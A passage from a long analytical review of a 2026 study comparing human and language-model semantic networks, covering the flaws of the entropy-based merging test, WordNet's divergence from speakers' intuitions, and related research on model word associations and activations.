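| square and crossing links | dog–leash | none | 0.46 | 0.49 | merge |

A general rule explains all three results. Call the closest pair x and y, the third network z, and the merged pair xy. The score rises only if

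(hₓᵧ + h_z) / 2 < (hₓ + hᵧ + h_z) / 3

which is the same as

h_z < 2(hₓ + hᵧ) − 3hₓᵧ

The similarity of x and y affects the merging decision through hₓᵧ, the entropy of the merged network. But the decision also depends on h_z, and a low h_z makes a merger more likely. If x and y are identical, then hₓ, hᵧ and hₓᵧ are equal and the rule becomes h_z < hₓ, so the algorithm merges two identical networks only when the third has a lower entropy than they do.

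In the test of whether association and category relations can be merged, the third network is the one built from definitions. Its entropy can therefore affect the result, even though the test is not about definitions.

The entropy of a network of n words is at most log₂(n − 1) bits, which it reaches when every word is linked equally to every other. This limit is 13.98 bits for the smallest of the nine networks, the human definitions, and 15.25 for the largest, Llama's associations. Adding links to a network usually raises its entropy, while concentrating them on a few words lowers it. The test's result therefore depends on the number of words and the density of the links, as well as the overlap between the networks.

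These effects may be smaller in networks of tens of thousands of words than in a toy example. None of the nine networks is close to the extreme case of a single link with an entropy of 0. But the differences in q that determine the test's result can also be small, so it would be unsafe to assume that the effects cancel out.

### The failure in print

Manlio De Domenico, who helped to create the method, has described this failure. Ghavasieh and De Domenico (2020), in *Enhancing transport properties in interconnected systems without altering their structure*, include an appendix titled "When and why the structural reducibility fails". They consider L networks, of which m are identical. Let S be the entropy of each identical network, and let S + δ be the average entropy of the others. After n mergers among the identical networks, the mean entropy is

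S + δ (L − m) / (L − n)

If δ is positive, meaning the other networks have higher entropy on average, each merger of identical networks makes the denominator smaller and the mean larger. The score falls each time, so the algorithm keeps the copies apart. With L = 3, m = 2, S = 0 and δ = 1.5, the formula gives the means of 0.5 and 0.75 from the example of the two single links. Ghavasieh and De Domenico also show that the test fails on ten networks, nine of them identical.

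The 2015 paper already contained a milder sign of the problem. De Domenico and colleagues made 20 networks by randomly rewiring between 5% and 95% of the links in one network of 5,000 nodes. The copies with the least rewiring were nearly the same as the original, but q fell with every merger, so the test kept all 20 separate. De Domenico and colleagues correctly explain that each network had some links that the others lacked, but this means the test can classify networks as irreducible when they differ only slightly. The score barely changed over the first few mergers, so the shape of the curve was more informative than its peak.

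They also warn that some organisms' protein interactions are poorly known, and that the missing data can change the result unpredictably. Word networks are incomplete too, because one hundred sets of responses per cue will miss many rarer associations, and the filters then remove any that appear only once.

The software adds another source of uncertainty. Abramski and colleagues used the program that accompanied the 2015 paper. Its documentation, *multired* (Nicosia, 2015), describes two ways of computing entropy, an exact one and one that replaces x log x with a polynomial, by default of the tenth order, fitted over the range from 0 to 1. In a network of 20,000 words, the eigenvalues average 1/20,000, which is at the end of the range where the curve is steepest and a polynomial fits it least well. An error of 0.0001 for each eigenvalue would add up to 2 bits if all the errors went the same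 way. The exact version avoids this error but is slow for networks of this size. Abramski and colleagues do not specify which version they used.

### Proposed repairs

One fix replaces the von Neumann entropy with a score based on *algorithmic complexity*, which in its general sense is the length of the shortest program that can reproduce something. A set of networks that repeats itself should therefore have a shorter description than one that doesn't. *Algorithmic complexity of multiplex networks* (2019) tests this score on four artificial systems: ten identical networks, ten different ones, five identical pairs, and nine identical networks with one different. The score found the correct grouping in every case, while the entropy sometimes did not. On real networks, it merged less than the entropy did and kept more of the original structure. This fix is the most relevant to the 2026 study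 because it addresses the same question as the original test.

Ghavasieh and De Domenico propose a different measure, based on movement through the networks. They compare the entropy of a random walk that can switch between networks with the average entropy of walks that stay within one network. In a test with five identical networks and five different random ones, their method found the redundant networks. However, it chooses groups that make movement faster, as when two airlines sell a joint ticket, and networks grouped this way need not have the same links. A random walk between words somewhat resembles spreading activation, so the method may have some use for semantic memory.

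*Assessing the Robustness and Reducibility of Multiplex Networks with Embedding-Aided Interlayer Similarities* (Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the score q but changes how the algorithm chooses which networks to merge. It replaces the Jensen–Shannon distance with one computed from learned vectors for the nodes. This can find better pairs to merge, and in *Candida* it reached a higher q than four other distances. But it does not fix the failure with identical networks, which comes from q itself.

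The choice of method can greatly change how many networks remain. London's public transport data has 13 networks, one for each rail line. The original test merges one pair and leaves 12 networks. The random-walk method of Ghavasieh and De Domenico leaves nine groups. When Nan and colleagues kept the original score but chose pairs by mutual information, a measure of how well one network predicts another, the best stage had three networks left.

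Researchers also disagree about what a merger should preserve. According to *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (2026), a review, some methods try to preserve entropy, others the network's division into communities, and others how things spread through it. A finding that two networks can be merged therefore shows only that merging them preserves whatever the chosen score measures.

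One safeguard is to report simpler measures alongside the test. *The Multilayer Structure of Corporate Networks* (van Lidth de Jeude, Aste and Caldarelli, 2018) applied the merging test to networks of companies connected by ownership, shared directors, joint research and stock prices. It also computed the share of links that each pair of networks had in common, which was at most 6%, and used a regression to show that the ownership, director and research networks each helped explain the stock correlations. All three methods supported keeping the networks separate. The share of common links is especially useful because it depends only on the two networks being compared. In the four-word examples, it would be 100% for the identical networks that the test kept separate and 0% for the square and the crossing links that it merged.

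## What did the merging test find, and does the conclusion follow?

In the merging test, Abramski and colleagues got the highest score for the human data when they kept all three networks separate. For both Mistral and Llama, the score was highest when they combined the association and category networks and left the definition network separate. They conclude that the models lack the taxonomic knowledge that people have. That conclusion depends on treating WordNet as a record of what people know, and on prompts that may have called for words that don't exist.

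### The result and the proposed explanation

The study draws on dual-process theories from psychology, which distinguish fast, automatic thinking ("System 1") from slow, deliberate thinking ("System 2"). Abramski and colleagues use free associations as a proxy for System 1, and definitions and category relations as proxies for System 2. On this reading, people keep several kinds of conceptual knowledge in separate structures, while in the models association and category knowledge largely overlap. In the introduction, Abramski and colleagues suggest that language models lack taxonomic knowledge, but in the discussion they say more cautiously that some models may not capture all the relations that people know.

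The nine networks differ in density as well as size. The table gives each one's density as the number of links per 10,000 possible word pairs.

| Source | Association | Definitions | Category relations | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11 | 6 | 2 | all three stay separate |
| Mistral | 10 | 11 | 7 | association and category merge |
| Llama | 7 | 12 | 3 | association and category merge |

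To explain the mergers, Abramski and colleagues examined the category relations the models had supplied and found that many were actually associations, especially where no correct answer existed. *Chair* has no antonym, for example, but the models tended to answer *table* rather than nothing. If *table* is also a free association of *chair*, the same link appears in both networks, and enough such links would make the networks look alike. This explanation is plausible, but they don't report how many of the category links were wrong.

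The study also tested for gender stereotypes. Abramski and colleagues simulated spreading activation in each network, starting from five pairs of words such as *woman* and *man*, and measured how much activation reached 172 stereotyped words such as *nurse* and *doctor*. In the human networks, stereotypes were strongest among associations and much weaker among definitions and category links, and this held for all four topics (personality traits, home and career, art and science, and professions). In the models, the pattern varied by topic. Abramski and colleagues suggest that the structure of conceptual knowledge helps regulate bias in people but not in these models. However, both of the less biased human networks come from WordNet, so the result may only show that lexicographers' entries contain fewer stereotypes than ordinary people's first thoughts.

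### Does density explain the merger?

In their discussion, Abramski and colleagues note that the human category network is extremely sparse and the models' networks much less so, which they attribute to the models filling gaps with associations. This fits Mistral, whose category network is about four times as dense as the human one, but it fits Llama less well. In their results section, they describe Llama's category network as "very sparse, similar to humans", and it has only 17% more links than the human one. Words in the human data have an average of 26 links in the association network and 6 in the category network, compared with 28 and 8 for Llama and 20 and 18 for Mistral. By this measure Llama is closer to people than to Mistral, yet its networks merge as Mistral's do. Density can affect the test's outcome, but it can't fully explain why the models' networks merge.

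The chair and table explanation also requires many false links. If a model had invented one antonym for each of the roughly 12,000 cue words, these would make up at most 11% of the links in Llama's category network and 5% of those in Mistral's, which has over 140,000 more links than the human one. The models may have given several false antonyms per word, since the researchers asked about each sense separately, or they may also have given associations when asked for synonyms, hypernyms and hyponyms. Many of the extra links could also be correct but missing from WordNet.

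Vocabulary differences between the category and association networks don't cleanly distinguish people from models either. The human category network has almost 10,000 more words than the human association network, so at least 29% of its words can't appear in the association network. This makes the two networks less similar, whatever their structure. At least 23% of the words in Mistral's category network are missing from its association network, but those two networks still merged. Llama's association network is larger than its category network and could contain all of the category network's words.

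The models' definition networks are about twice as dense as the human one, which usually means higher entropy. Two networks merge more easily when the third has low entropy, so the extra density should have made mergers harder. The definitions therefore probably did not cause the mergers.

### Who wrote the human networks?

The more serious problem is that lexicographers spent years checking and revising the human category network, while the models' category networks record quick answers to a prompt. If the networks differ, the cause could be either this editing or a difference between people and models.

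For example, *animal* is a hypernym of *dog* in WordNet, but not a direct one. If Abramski and colleagues used only direct links, as the average of six links per word suggests, their human category network has no link between the two words. A person asked what kind of thing a dog is would probably say "an animal", and might well say the same in free association. A model that gave *animal* both times would be right both times, but its two networks would share a link that the human networks can't. Some of the overlap between a model's two networks could therefore come from good answers.

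*Misalignment of Semantic Relation Knowledge between WordNet and Human Intuition* (Cao, Teufel and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence that WordNet differs from what speakers say. In the study, 48 English-speaking crowd workers completed sentences such as "a dog is a kind of a ___" for 1,304 nouns, giving up to five words each time. The sentences covered part and whole as well as the four category relations. More than 60% of the pairs they produced had no direct link of any of these kinds in WordNet.

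For hypernyms, only 8% of people's answers matched a direct link in WordNet. Another 16% were hypernyms further up the hierarchy, as *animal* is for *dog*. About three quarters of the answers matched neither. Some of these must be careless or loose, since only four people completed each sentence, but carelessness doesn't explain why WordNet also has no link for some of the hypernyms that people gave most consistently. The number of steps between two words in WordNet was almost unrelated to how often people gave the pair, with a rank correlation of −0.09 for hypernyms and −0.18 for hyponyms.

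A category network built from people's answers would therefore look quite different from the one in the 2026 study, but it wouldn't necessarily merge with their associations. The answers that Cao and colleagues collected might be as distinct from free associations as WordNet's links are, and nobody seems to have tested this.

One "human" result in the 2026 study probably comes from WordNet. In the human category network, even words stereotyped as female, such as *nurse* and *laundry*, were more strongly connected to male words than to female ones. Abramski and colleagues suggest that this is because *man* may also mean mankind in WordNet. That explanation is reasonable, but it concerns the history of English and how WordNet records it, and we can learn little from it about how people's memories are organised.

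A later study from Stella's laboratory suggests that the result of the merging test depends on how researchers build the network. Haim, Haim and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing multiplex semantic networks as multifaceted representations of creative associative knowledge*, collected responses from 518 people in Austria, the United States, Singapore and Italy. Participants listed words on a topic, gave free associations, wrote a short essay, and wrote chains of sentences in which each sentence reused a word from the one before. The researchers processed the chains in two ways. One method extracted the reused words and treated them as a list. The other treated the chains as running text, like the essays, and connected words that were close together in a sentence's grammatical structure.

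The networks from the essays often merged with the networks from the sentence chains treated as text, although they came from different tasks. But the two networks built from the same sentence chains did not merge with each other in any of the best groupings. In this study, networks merged more reliably when they were built the same way than when they were built from the same responses. In the April study, the human association and category networks come from very different sources, a crowd of volunteers and a database. A model's versions of both come from lists of words it gave in reply to a cue, so we might expect them to be more alike than the human networks for that reason alone.

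Haim and colleagues also gave the same tasks to a small language model, Qwen3-4B, which played the part of each participant. They tested the more and less creative halves of each country's participants separately, giving eight comparisons between people and the model. By a count of their results, the best grouping was identical in three comparisons, the human networks merged further in three, and the model's merged further in two. So neither the human nor the model networks were consistently easier to merge. But the networks of the model's simulated high- and low-creativity groups merged with each other in all four countries, while those of real people did so only in Italy. None of this concerns category relations, and Haim and colleagues say they use the model only as a baseline and don't aim to draw broader conclusions about AI systems.

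### Asking for the opposite of a chair

Abramski and colleagues write that a human knows that *chair* has no antonym. This is probably true, but we can't infer from it what people would answer if asked for one.

A Polish experiment comes close to testing this. In *Relacja przeciwieństwa znaczeniowego między dwiema jednostkami leksykalnymi z perspektywy przeciętnego użytkownika języka*, Mikołajczak-Matyja (2019) used 12 nouns that have no established opposite in Polish. The 720 participants, who were university students and school pupils, were told to write the word most opposite in meaning to each noun they saw and not to skip any. Each noun was shown to 180 participants, and at least 95% of them gave an answer. For *door*, 48% wrote *window*. For *window*, 41% wrote *wall*, and for *heart*, 22% wrote *brain*. *Pocket* produced 80 different answers, of which the most common was *hole*.

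Giving *window* as the opposite of *door* is much like giving *table* for *chair*. People who may know that a door has no opposite still supply one when the form requires an answer. The instruction not to skip any word makes this less surprising, and seeing the nouns in a longer list that included adjectives may have led participants to expect an answer for every word. But the experiment shows that a false antonym is weak evidence that someone lacks the concept.

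People also rarely decline to answer when the instructions are less strict. Paradis, Willners and Jones (2009), in *Good and bad opposites*, asked 50 English speakers to write the best opposites they could think of for 85 adjectives. Participants left 94 of the 4,250 answers blank, or about 2%. All 50 gave *good* for *bad*, but they gave 29 different opposites for *calm*. Most blanks were for words people disagreed on, so participants sometimes noticed that a word had no clear opposite. Adjectives have opposites more often than nouns do, so this task is easier than finding an antonym for *chair*.

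The 2026 paper doesn't print the wording of its category prompts, and its data and code are available only on request, so readers can't tell from the paper whether the prompts allowed the models to decline. The remark that the models gave *table* "rather than providing nothing at all" implies that the researchers would have accepted an empty answer, but it doesn't show that the prompt told the models so.

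The prompt that Abramski and colleagues used for the earlier association data forbade any text beyond the three words, so the models had no option to decline. People in the Small World of Words project could apparently stop early, since one recorded response is "accidentally pressed enter instead of no more associations". After cleaning, 9.1% of the human responses were missing, against 5.6% of Mistral's and 3.3% of Llama's. These figures include answers that the researchers deleted, such as repetitions of the cue, so they are only a rough measure of willingness to decline. If the category prompt was written in the same style, the models were following instructions when they filled every gap.

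The example is also odd evidence of missing category knowledge. *Table* is wrong as an antonym of *chair*, but it isn't merely an association, as *sit* would be. The two words are co-hyponyms, since both are kinds of furniture. The Polish participants answered similarly. For 11 of the 12 nouns, between 40% and almost 90% of answers named another part of the same whole, such as a room or the body. Mikołajczak-Matyja takes this as evidence that speakers look for opposites among similar things. A model that answers *table* may be doing the same. The merging test doesn't distinguish this kind of mistake from a purely associative one, such as *leash* as a synonym of *dog*.

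### What two small models can show

Abramski and colleagues write that semantic relations are less differentiated "at the representational level" in the models than in humans. However, their data consist of answers to prompts, and they did not examine the models' activations. A model could encode the difference between a category relation and an association and still give an association when prompted for a word. A model could also produce a tidy category network without encoding that difference, by repeating dictionary entries from its training data.

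Psychologists also infer the structure of human memory from people's answers, so this objection partly applies to research on people. But they can check those inferences against reaction times, priming and the effects of brain damage, whereas the study relies only on answers for the two models.

The overlap could also come from the models' free associations rather than their category answers, because a model that responds to cues mostly with category words can get the same result on the test.

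Abramski and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Language models are sensitive to wording, so other prompts might have produced different networks. The paper also says the human data come from English speakers and reflect Western culture. The stereotype analysis could use only words in the networks, so the paper replaced *assertive* with *assert*. And networks leave out the rules and reasoning that System 2 is supposed to apply. Only the point about prompts bears directly on the merger. The human associations did come from English speakers, but the definitions and category relations did not, and the paper doesn't list the use of WordNet among its limits.

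The conclusion also rests on only two models, both small and from 2024 or earlier. Their results agree, but they are weak evidence about larger or newer models. The 2026 study also left out Haiku, the third model in the association dataset. The test needs only a model's answers, so researchers could run it on any model, including those whose parameters are not public.

### Controls that would settle the question

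As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the study or a reply to it. Some of the most useful checks would need no new data.

One check is to swap the category networks, testing human associations with Mistral's category network and Mistral's associations with WordNet. If only the first pair merges, the cause lies in the category answers, as Abramski and colleagues believe. If the second pair merges, the cause lies at least partly in the model's associations. Another check is to remove the antonyms and run the test again. If false antonyms like *table* produce the overlap, the models' networks should then stay separate.

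Researchers could also match the networks in size and density. They would keep only the words that all the networks share, delete links at random until each human network has as many as its model counterpart, and repeat the deletion many times to see how often the conclusion changes. They should also report the proportion of links that each pair of networks has in common.

The most important control does need new data, namely category relations from people who answer the same prompts as the models. If people's category answers also merged with their free associations, the difference between people and models would disappear. If people's networks stayed separate and the models' merged, the study's conclusion would be much stronger, at least for these models. The experiment is feasible. Cao and colleagues needed only 48 participants to cover 1,304 nouns, and in their broader evaluation they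 gave one task to both people and six language models. The full list of 11,545 cue words is about nine times as long, but a random sample would be enough if the researchers rebuilt all the networks on it.

The test should let both people and models answer "no such word". Cao and colleagues chose only nouns that had at least one valid answer for the relation in question, so we can't tell from their data how often people would decline. The best design would run the task with and without this option. If the models stop inventing antonyms once they can decline, the prompt caused the *table* answers. If the models still invent them and people don't, that would be evidence of a real difference in how models and people handle the relation.

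Researchers should also use several wordings for each relation. In their comparison with WordNet, Cao and colleagues used between four and nine, and checked that different wordings drew similar answers from people. The same check on models would show whether the merger persists when the prompt changes. The experiment should also include larger and more recent models. If the overlap shrinks as models improve, it is a weakness of small models. But if models that answer questions about categories correctly still show the overlap, it is better evidence of how models respond to a request for associations than of whether they know what kind of thing a dog is.

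## What do models' word associations look like beside people's?

The models' networks may also have merged because their associations are category-like, as when a model responds to *dog* with *wolf*, *hound* and *animal*.

The sizes of Llama's networks limit how much this can explain. Its association network has about five times as many links as its category network, so at most about 20% of its associations can also be category links. That share could be much higher for Mistral, whose category network is larger than its association network. Even Llama's 20% could matter if those are the associations it gives most often and the merging test used the link weights.

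### Synonyms but few antonyms

Linguists distinguish two patterns of word association. In the paradigmatic (same-category) pattern, the response is the same part of speech as the cue, such as *risky* for *dangerous*. In the syntagmatic (goes-with) pattern, the response is a different part of speech and often combines with the cue, such as *dog* for *dangerous*.

Vintar and Javoršek (2025), in *The truth is no diaper*, looked at both patterns in Slovene. They chose 40 emotional words, such as those for *freedom* and *pain*, and collected three associations per word from each of three models: Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GaMS-9B, which its developers had trained further on Slovene text. They then compared these with people's responses from the Slovene branch of the Small World of Words.

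The models' responses mostly shared the cue's part of speech or word family, and were often synonyms or near-synonyms. For *nevaren* (dangerous), they included the Slovene words for *risky*, *hazardous* and *danger*, while people's responses included *man* and *dog*. The models almost never gave antonyms, which people often give. Claude's responses overlapped with people's by 23% on average, Llama's by 18% and GaMS's by 14%. Even two groups of people rarely overlap by more than 40%, so the models' figures are better than they look.

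The models' synonyms support the idea that their associations are category-like, but their lack of antonyms counts against it. Antonymy is one of the four relations in the category networks, so a lack of antonyms in free association reduces the overlap between a model's association and category networks. If Mistral and Llama behave like the models in the Slovene study, their overlap must come from the other three relations or from false antonyms, such as *table* for *chair*.

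Vintar and Javoršek suggest that the lack of antonyms may also explain why the models' responses were more emotionally extreme. On a scale from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), responses to the negative cues averaged 0.37 for people and between 0.25 and 0.29 for the models. The antonym of a negative word is usually positive, so a few antonyms would raise the average. The pattern was weaker for positive cues, where GaMS scored slightly lower than people.

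This evidence is thin because Vintar and Javoršek judged the patterns by reading the responses, not counting them, and they say 40 cues are too few to generalise from. Two words can also share a part of speech without sharing a category, as *dog* and *leash* do.

### Has anyone counted the relations?

No one seems to have published a count of taxonomic and thematic responses from people and models to the same cues. The closest attempt is a Slovene experiment, *How Human-Like are Word Associations in Generative Models?* (Brglez, Vintar and Žagar, 2024), which trained two older models on human associations. It sorted responses into those based on meaning, on position in a phrase, on the form of the word, and those with no clear link to the cue. According to *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026), the models gave more responses with no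 clear link than people did, but the mix was otherwise similar. However, the meaning group doesn't separate taxonomic from thematic responses. It includes synonyms, members of the same set and any other conceptual link, so *wolf* and *leash* would both belong to it as responses to *dog*.

Liu (2022), in *WAX*, gave people's English associations finer labels, by type of relation, using explanations from the people who gave them. Vrabl, Vintar and Brglez (2026) made a Slovene version with 100 cues and labelled 700 responses with 21 relations in five groups, including a taxonomic group and a situational one. Two trained annotators labelled each response and often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Vrabl's master's thesis, for which the team collected the data, compares these associations with those of three models, but the published labels cover only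 the human responses.

Researchers could make a rough comparison without any new labels by computing the share of links in each model's association network, and in people's, that also appear in WordNet's category network. WordNet omits many pairs that speakers consider related, but the same omissions apply to people and models. If Mistral's share were much higher than people's, that would be good evidence that its associations are unusually category-like.

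### Variety and typicality

Rodriguez and colleagues studied variety and typicality in the same two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in a larger one, Qwen2.5 32B. They gave each model 490 cues from the Small World of Words, presenting each cue 100 times at four temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks less probable words. At a low temperature, it nearly always picks the most probable one.

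They measured variety by counting the different first responses to each cue. For typicality, they started from S, the share of people who gave response r to cue c, and scaled it:

typicality(c, r) = (S(c, r) − mean of S) / (standard deviation of S)

The mean and standard deviation cover all the different responses people gave to that cue. Suppose 100 people see *kitchen*, and 60 say *food*, 20 say *cook*, 10 say *sink* and 10 say *knife* (invented figures). The typicality of *food* is then about 1.7 and that of *sink* about −0.7. Averaged over all 100 responses, people score about 0.8. A model that always answered *food* would score 1.7, so a model can score higher than people do.

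| Respondent | Temperature | Different first responses per cue | Average typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 6.8 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

No model matched people on both variety and typicality at any temperature. Raising the temperature made Mistral's and Llama's responses more varied but less typical, while Qwen's hardly changed. Qwen's responses were very conventional and varied little, while the smaller models' were more varied and sometimes odd. For *beach*, people gave 30 different first responses, and 47% of people said *sand*, whereas Qwen produced *sand* every time at temperature 1.

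A typical response need not be taxonomic. Sand is neither a kind of beach nor a synonym for one, so the larger model gave a plain association for at least this cue. Typicality therefore can't show whether a model favours category words, and we would need labelled responses for that.

Temperature could also have affected the merging test. Abramski and colleagues do not report the temperature they used for the dataset. Rodriguez and colleagues asked for it without success and doubt that it was the usual 1. They found Mistral's responses more varied than Llama's at every temperature they tested, but in the network study, Llama's association network has nearly three times as many links as Mistral's. The two models may have run at different temperatures, or the compressed versions used for the dataset may behave differently from the full versions that Rodriguez and colleagues used. In either case,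 the density of an association network partly reflects how researchers ran the model.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) uses the same association data to build networks around words from three psychological theories, which cover personality, stereotypes and moral values. The human and model networks shared fewer than half of their words, and the models missed many words that people gave. Mistral's clusters of words resembled people's more than Llama's did. But both models' networks merged in the network study, so how human-like a model's associations are doesn't seem to determine that result.

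### Is a cat closer to a rat or to a meow?

Free association allows any word as a response, so it doesn't separate the words a model could link to a cue from the one it happens to produce first. Triplet (or triad) tasks limit the options. Some require choosing which of two words is closer to a third, and others require choosing which two of three words go together best, leaving an odd one out.

In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) tested 32 open-weight models with at most nine billion parameters on 2,539 triplets that people had already judged. Each triplet had a target word and two options. For every model, they checked which option's activations were closer to those of the target word. They also asked the instruction-tuned models directly to choose between the options.

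On average, a person agreed with the majority 82% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B also reached 82%, both in its answers and in its activations. The activation figures come from each model's best layer, which inflates them slightly. Smaller models did worse when asked directly. The smallest Qwen 2.5, with half a billion parameters, reached 80% from its activations but only 44% from its answers, which is below chance. A small model's activations can therefore contain more than its answers show.

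Most people judged *meow* to be closer in meaning to *cat* than *rat* is, but in every model not yet tuned to follow instructions, the activations for *rat* were closer. People matched *dryer* with *lint* and *surfboard* with *pier*, while the models matched them with *dishwasher* and *toothbrush*. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that people sometimes judge by association where models judge by type, though they warn against drawing strong conclusions from a few examples. They chose these examples because people largely agreed on an answer and all the models disagreed with it, so the cases are extreme. Still, if small models could represent only associations, we would expect the opposite pattern.

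The models' choices are not always good taxonomy either. A surfboard and a toothbrush are both manufactured objects, and have little else in common.

De Deyne (2024), in *Evaluating human-like similarity biases at every scale in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on three sets of 100 triads. In one set, each triad combined random words, such as *hyena*, *radish* and *somersault*. In the other two, each triad combined concrete words from one category, such as fruits, or abstract words from one category, such as emotions. People had picked the most related pair in each triad, and GPT-4 rated every pair from 0 to 20. Its ratings correlated with people's choices at 0.84 for the random words, 0.81 for the concrete ones and 0.77 for the abstract ones. The correlations for older word vectors were 0.52, 0.64 and 0.62.

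De Deyne then asked GPT-4 to rate pairs for similarity in one prompt and for relatedness in another. Similarity ratings explained more of people's choices among concrete words, and relatedness ratings explained more among random words. So GPT-4 could distinguish similarity from relatedness on request, as the network study's category and association prompts require. However, De Deyne's prompts included worked examples, such as a score of 13 for relatedness and 2 for similarity for *dog* and *bone*, which the network study may not have provided.

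*Characterizing Human and Zero-Shot GPT-3.5 Object-Similarity Judgments* (McKnight and Fyshe, 2024) found that many of the same dimensions explained people's judgements of object similarity and those of GPT-3.5, an earlier model. But mixing GPT-3.5's answers into the human data changed the results, so the two were not interchangeable.

### Does the structure change with the task?

If people have a stable conceptual structure, different tasks should reveal roughly the same structure. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this with 30 concepts, half tools and half reptiles and amphibians. From each of three tasks (listing features, judging triplets and rating the similarity of pairs), they built a map that placed similar concepts close together. They measured how much of the variation in distances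 on one map was explained by another.

People's maps agreed well, even though the features came from Dutch-speaking Belgians and the other judgements came from Americans more than a decade later. Features and triplets shared 96% of the variation, features and pair ratings 84%, and triplets and pair ratings 72%. GPT-3's maps agreed less, and the one from its pair ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in the other two. Suresh and colleagues concluded that models may lack the stable conceptual core that people have.

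Their results support the narrower conclusion that most of GPT-3's inconsistency came from one task. Its feature and triplet maps shared 72% of the variation, the same as the maps from people's triplets and pair ratings. The choice of concepts also makes agreement easy, since any two maps that separate the tools from the reptiles will resemble each other. Most of the human maps showed little structure within the two groups, so the high agreement is weak evidence that the maps match on finer distinctions.

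GPT-4 looks more stable than GPT-3. When De Deyne presented the words in pairs instead of triads, GPT-4's relatedness ratings still predicted people's choices, with correlations of 0.85 for random words, 0.74 for concrete ones and 0.81 for abstract ones. De Deyne contrasts this with the GPT-3 result, but the new test was easier because GPT-4 gave ratings from 0 to 20 in both formats, and De Deyne compared each format with people's choices, not with the other format. The instability that Suresh and colleagues found may therefore have been a weakness of early models, but no study here repeats their three tasks on a current one.

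### From answers to activations

Researchers can check how well an open-weight model's answers reflect its activations. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Associations to Activations* with eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Mistral 7B. They collected over 17.5 million trials on 5,000 common English nouns.

In the free-association task, they asked for the five words most closely related to each noun, and repeated this 126 times. In the forced-choice task, they showed the noun with 16 others and asked for the two most closely related. They ran 313 such trials per noun to compare it with every other word in the vocabulary.

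They counted two cues as similar if they drew similar responses. In their illustration, *cat* draws *pet*, *mew*, *fur* and *dog*, and *dog* draws *pet*, *wuf*, *fur* and *cat*. Two of the four responses match, so the similarity is 0.5. The main comparison also gives less weight to responses that many cues draw. They then computed the similarity between the activations for each pair of words, and correlated the two sets of similarities across 500,000 pairs.

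Forced choice was clearly better than free association at predicting how close words are in the models' activations. Averaged over models and layers, its correlation with the activations was between 0.35 and 0.46, depending on the text in which the model read the word, compared with 0.14 to 0.20 for free association. For Llama, the correlations were about 0.52 for forced choice and 0.24 for free association, and for Mistral they were 0.33 to 0.46 and 0.14 to 0.19. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for 4% of the variation in how close words are in the activations, and one of 0.46 accounts for 21%.

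Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the gap to how the responses are spread. In free association, most pairs of cues share few responses or none, so their similarity is close to zero and the measure can't rank them. Forced choice makes the model compare each cue with the same set of words. Their results for each word's five nearest neighbours fit this explanation. The overlap with the activations was 20% for forced choice and 18% for free association, so free association identifies a word's closest neighbours about as well as forced choice does, but it provides little information about the rest of the vocabulary.

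Other models' activations predicted a model's own activations better than forced-choice answers or free associations did. The average of the other models' activations correlated with the model's own at between 0.57 and 0.80. Schiekiera and colleagues explained about 57% of the variation in the similarity of words left out of the fitting by using other models and older word vectors. Adding forced-choice answers explained another two percentage points, and adding free associations only 0.2.

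The study covers only common nouns, and its free-association prompt asked for closely related words instead of the first words to come to mind. It also reduces each pair of words to a single degree of closeness, so it doesn't test whether activations distinguish the relation between *dog* and *wolf* from the relation between *dog* and *leash*.

Even so, it weakens the inference from the merged networks to how the models represent words, because both of the models' networks are built from freely produced words, which Schiekiera and colleagues found less informative. Links in such a network are fairly good evidence, since a model that repeatedly answers *wolf* to *dog* does connect the two. Missing links, which a merging test also depends on, are much weaker evidence. For example, Qwen's unvarying answer of *sand* doesn't mean that it has no connection between *beach* and *sea*.

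Researchers could build the networks from choices instead of free responses. They would show a model *dog* with the same list of words twice, asking once for words of the same kind and once for words that come to mind with it. If the list included both *wolf* and *leash*, a model that picked *wolf* for the first question and *leash* for the second would have separated the two relations, whichever word it tends to produce first. People could take the same test, and its results would not depend on how varied a model's free responses are.

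## Can models name hypernyms, synonyms and antonyms as well as people?

Picking *wolf* from a list is easier than producing it unaided. Researchers built Mistral's and Llama's category networks from the models' answers, so the networks can't be better than those answers. If models often get such questions wrong, their networks may have merged because of ordinary errors, but if they answer about as well as people do, the merger needs another explanation.

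### Filling in the blank

The oldest way to test whether a language model can name hypernyms is to give it the start of a sentence, such as "a robin is a", and see which word it predicts next. In 2020 Allyson Ettinger tried this on BERT, an early model that fills in missing words, and its first choice was right for about 40% of 18 nouns. The same year, Ravichander and colleagues tested 576 words and found that BERT's accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.44 when they made the words plural. Hanna and Mareček (2021) compared several wordings, and BERT's accuracy reached 0.48 in their best setting.

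Small differences in a prompt can change the answer. BERT's top choices included *tool* and *weapon* after "a hammer is a", but *object* and *instrument* after "a hammer is an", so the article alone ruled out many correct words. None of these early studies gave people the same task, so it is hard to say whether 0.48 is a poor score or a decent one.

### The same sentences for people and models

Cao and colleagues (2024) gave people and six models the same 10,507 unfinished sentences. The sentences covered the four category relations and the two directions of part and whole (a wall is part of a building, and a building has walls). Each relation had several wordings, such as "a robin is a kind of a" and "the word robin has a more specific meaning than the word". The models were two sizes of BERT, two sizes of the related RoBERTa, and Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

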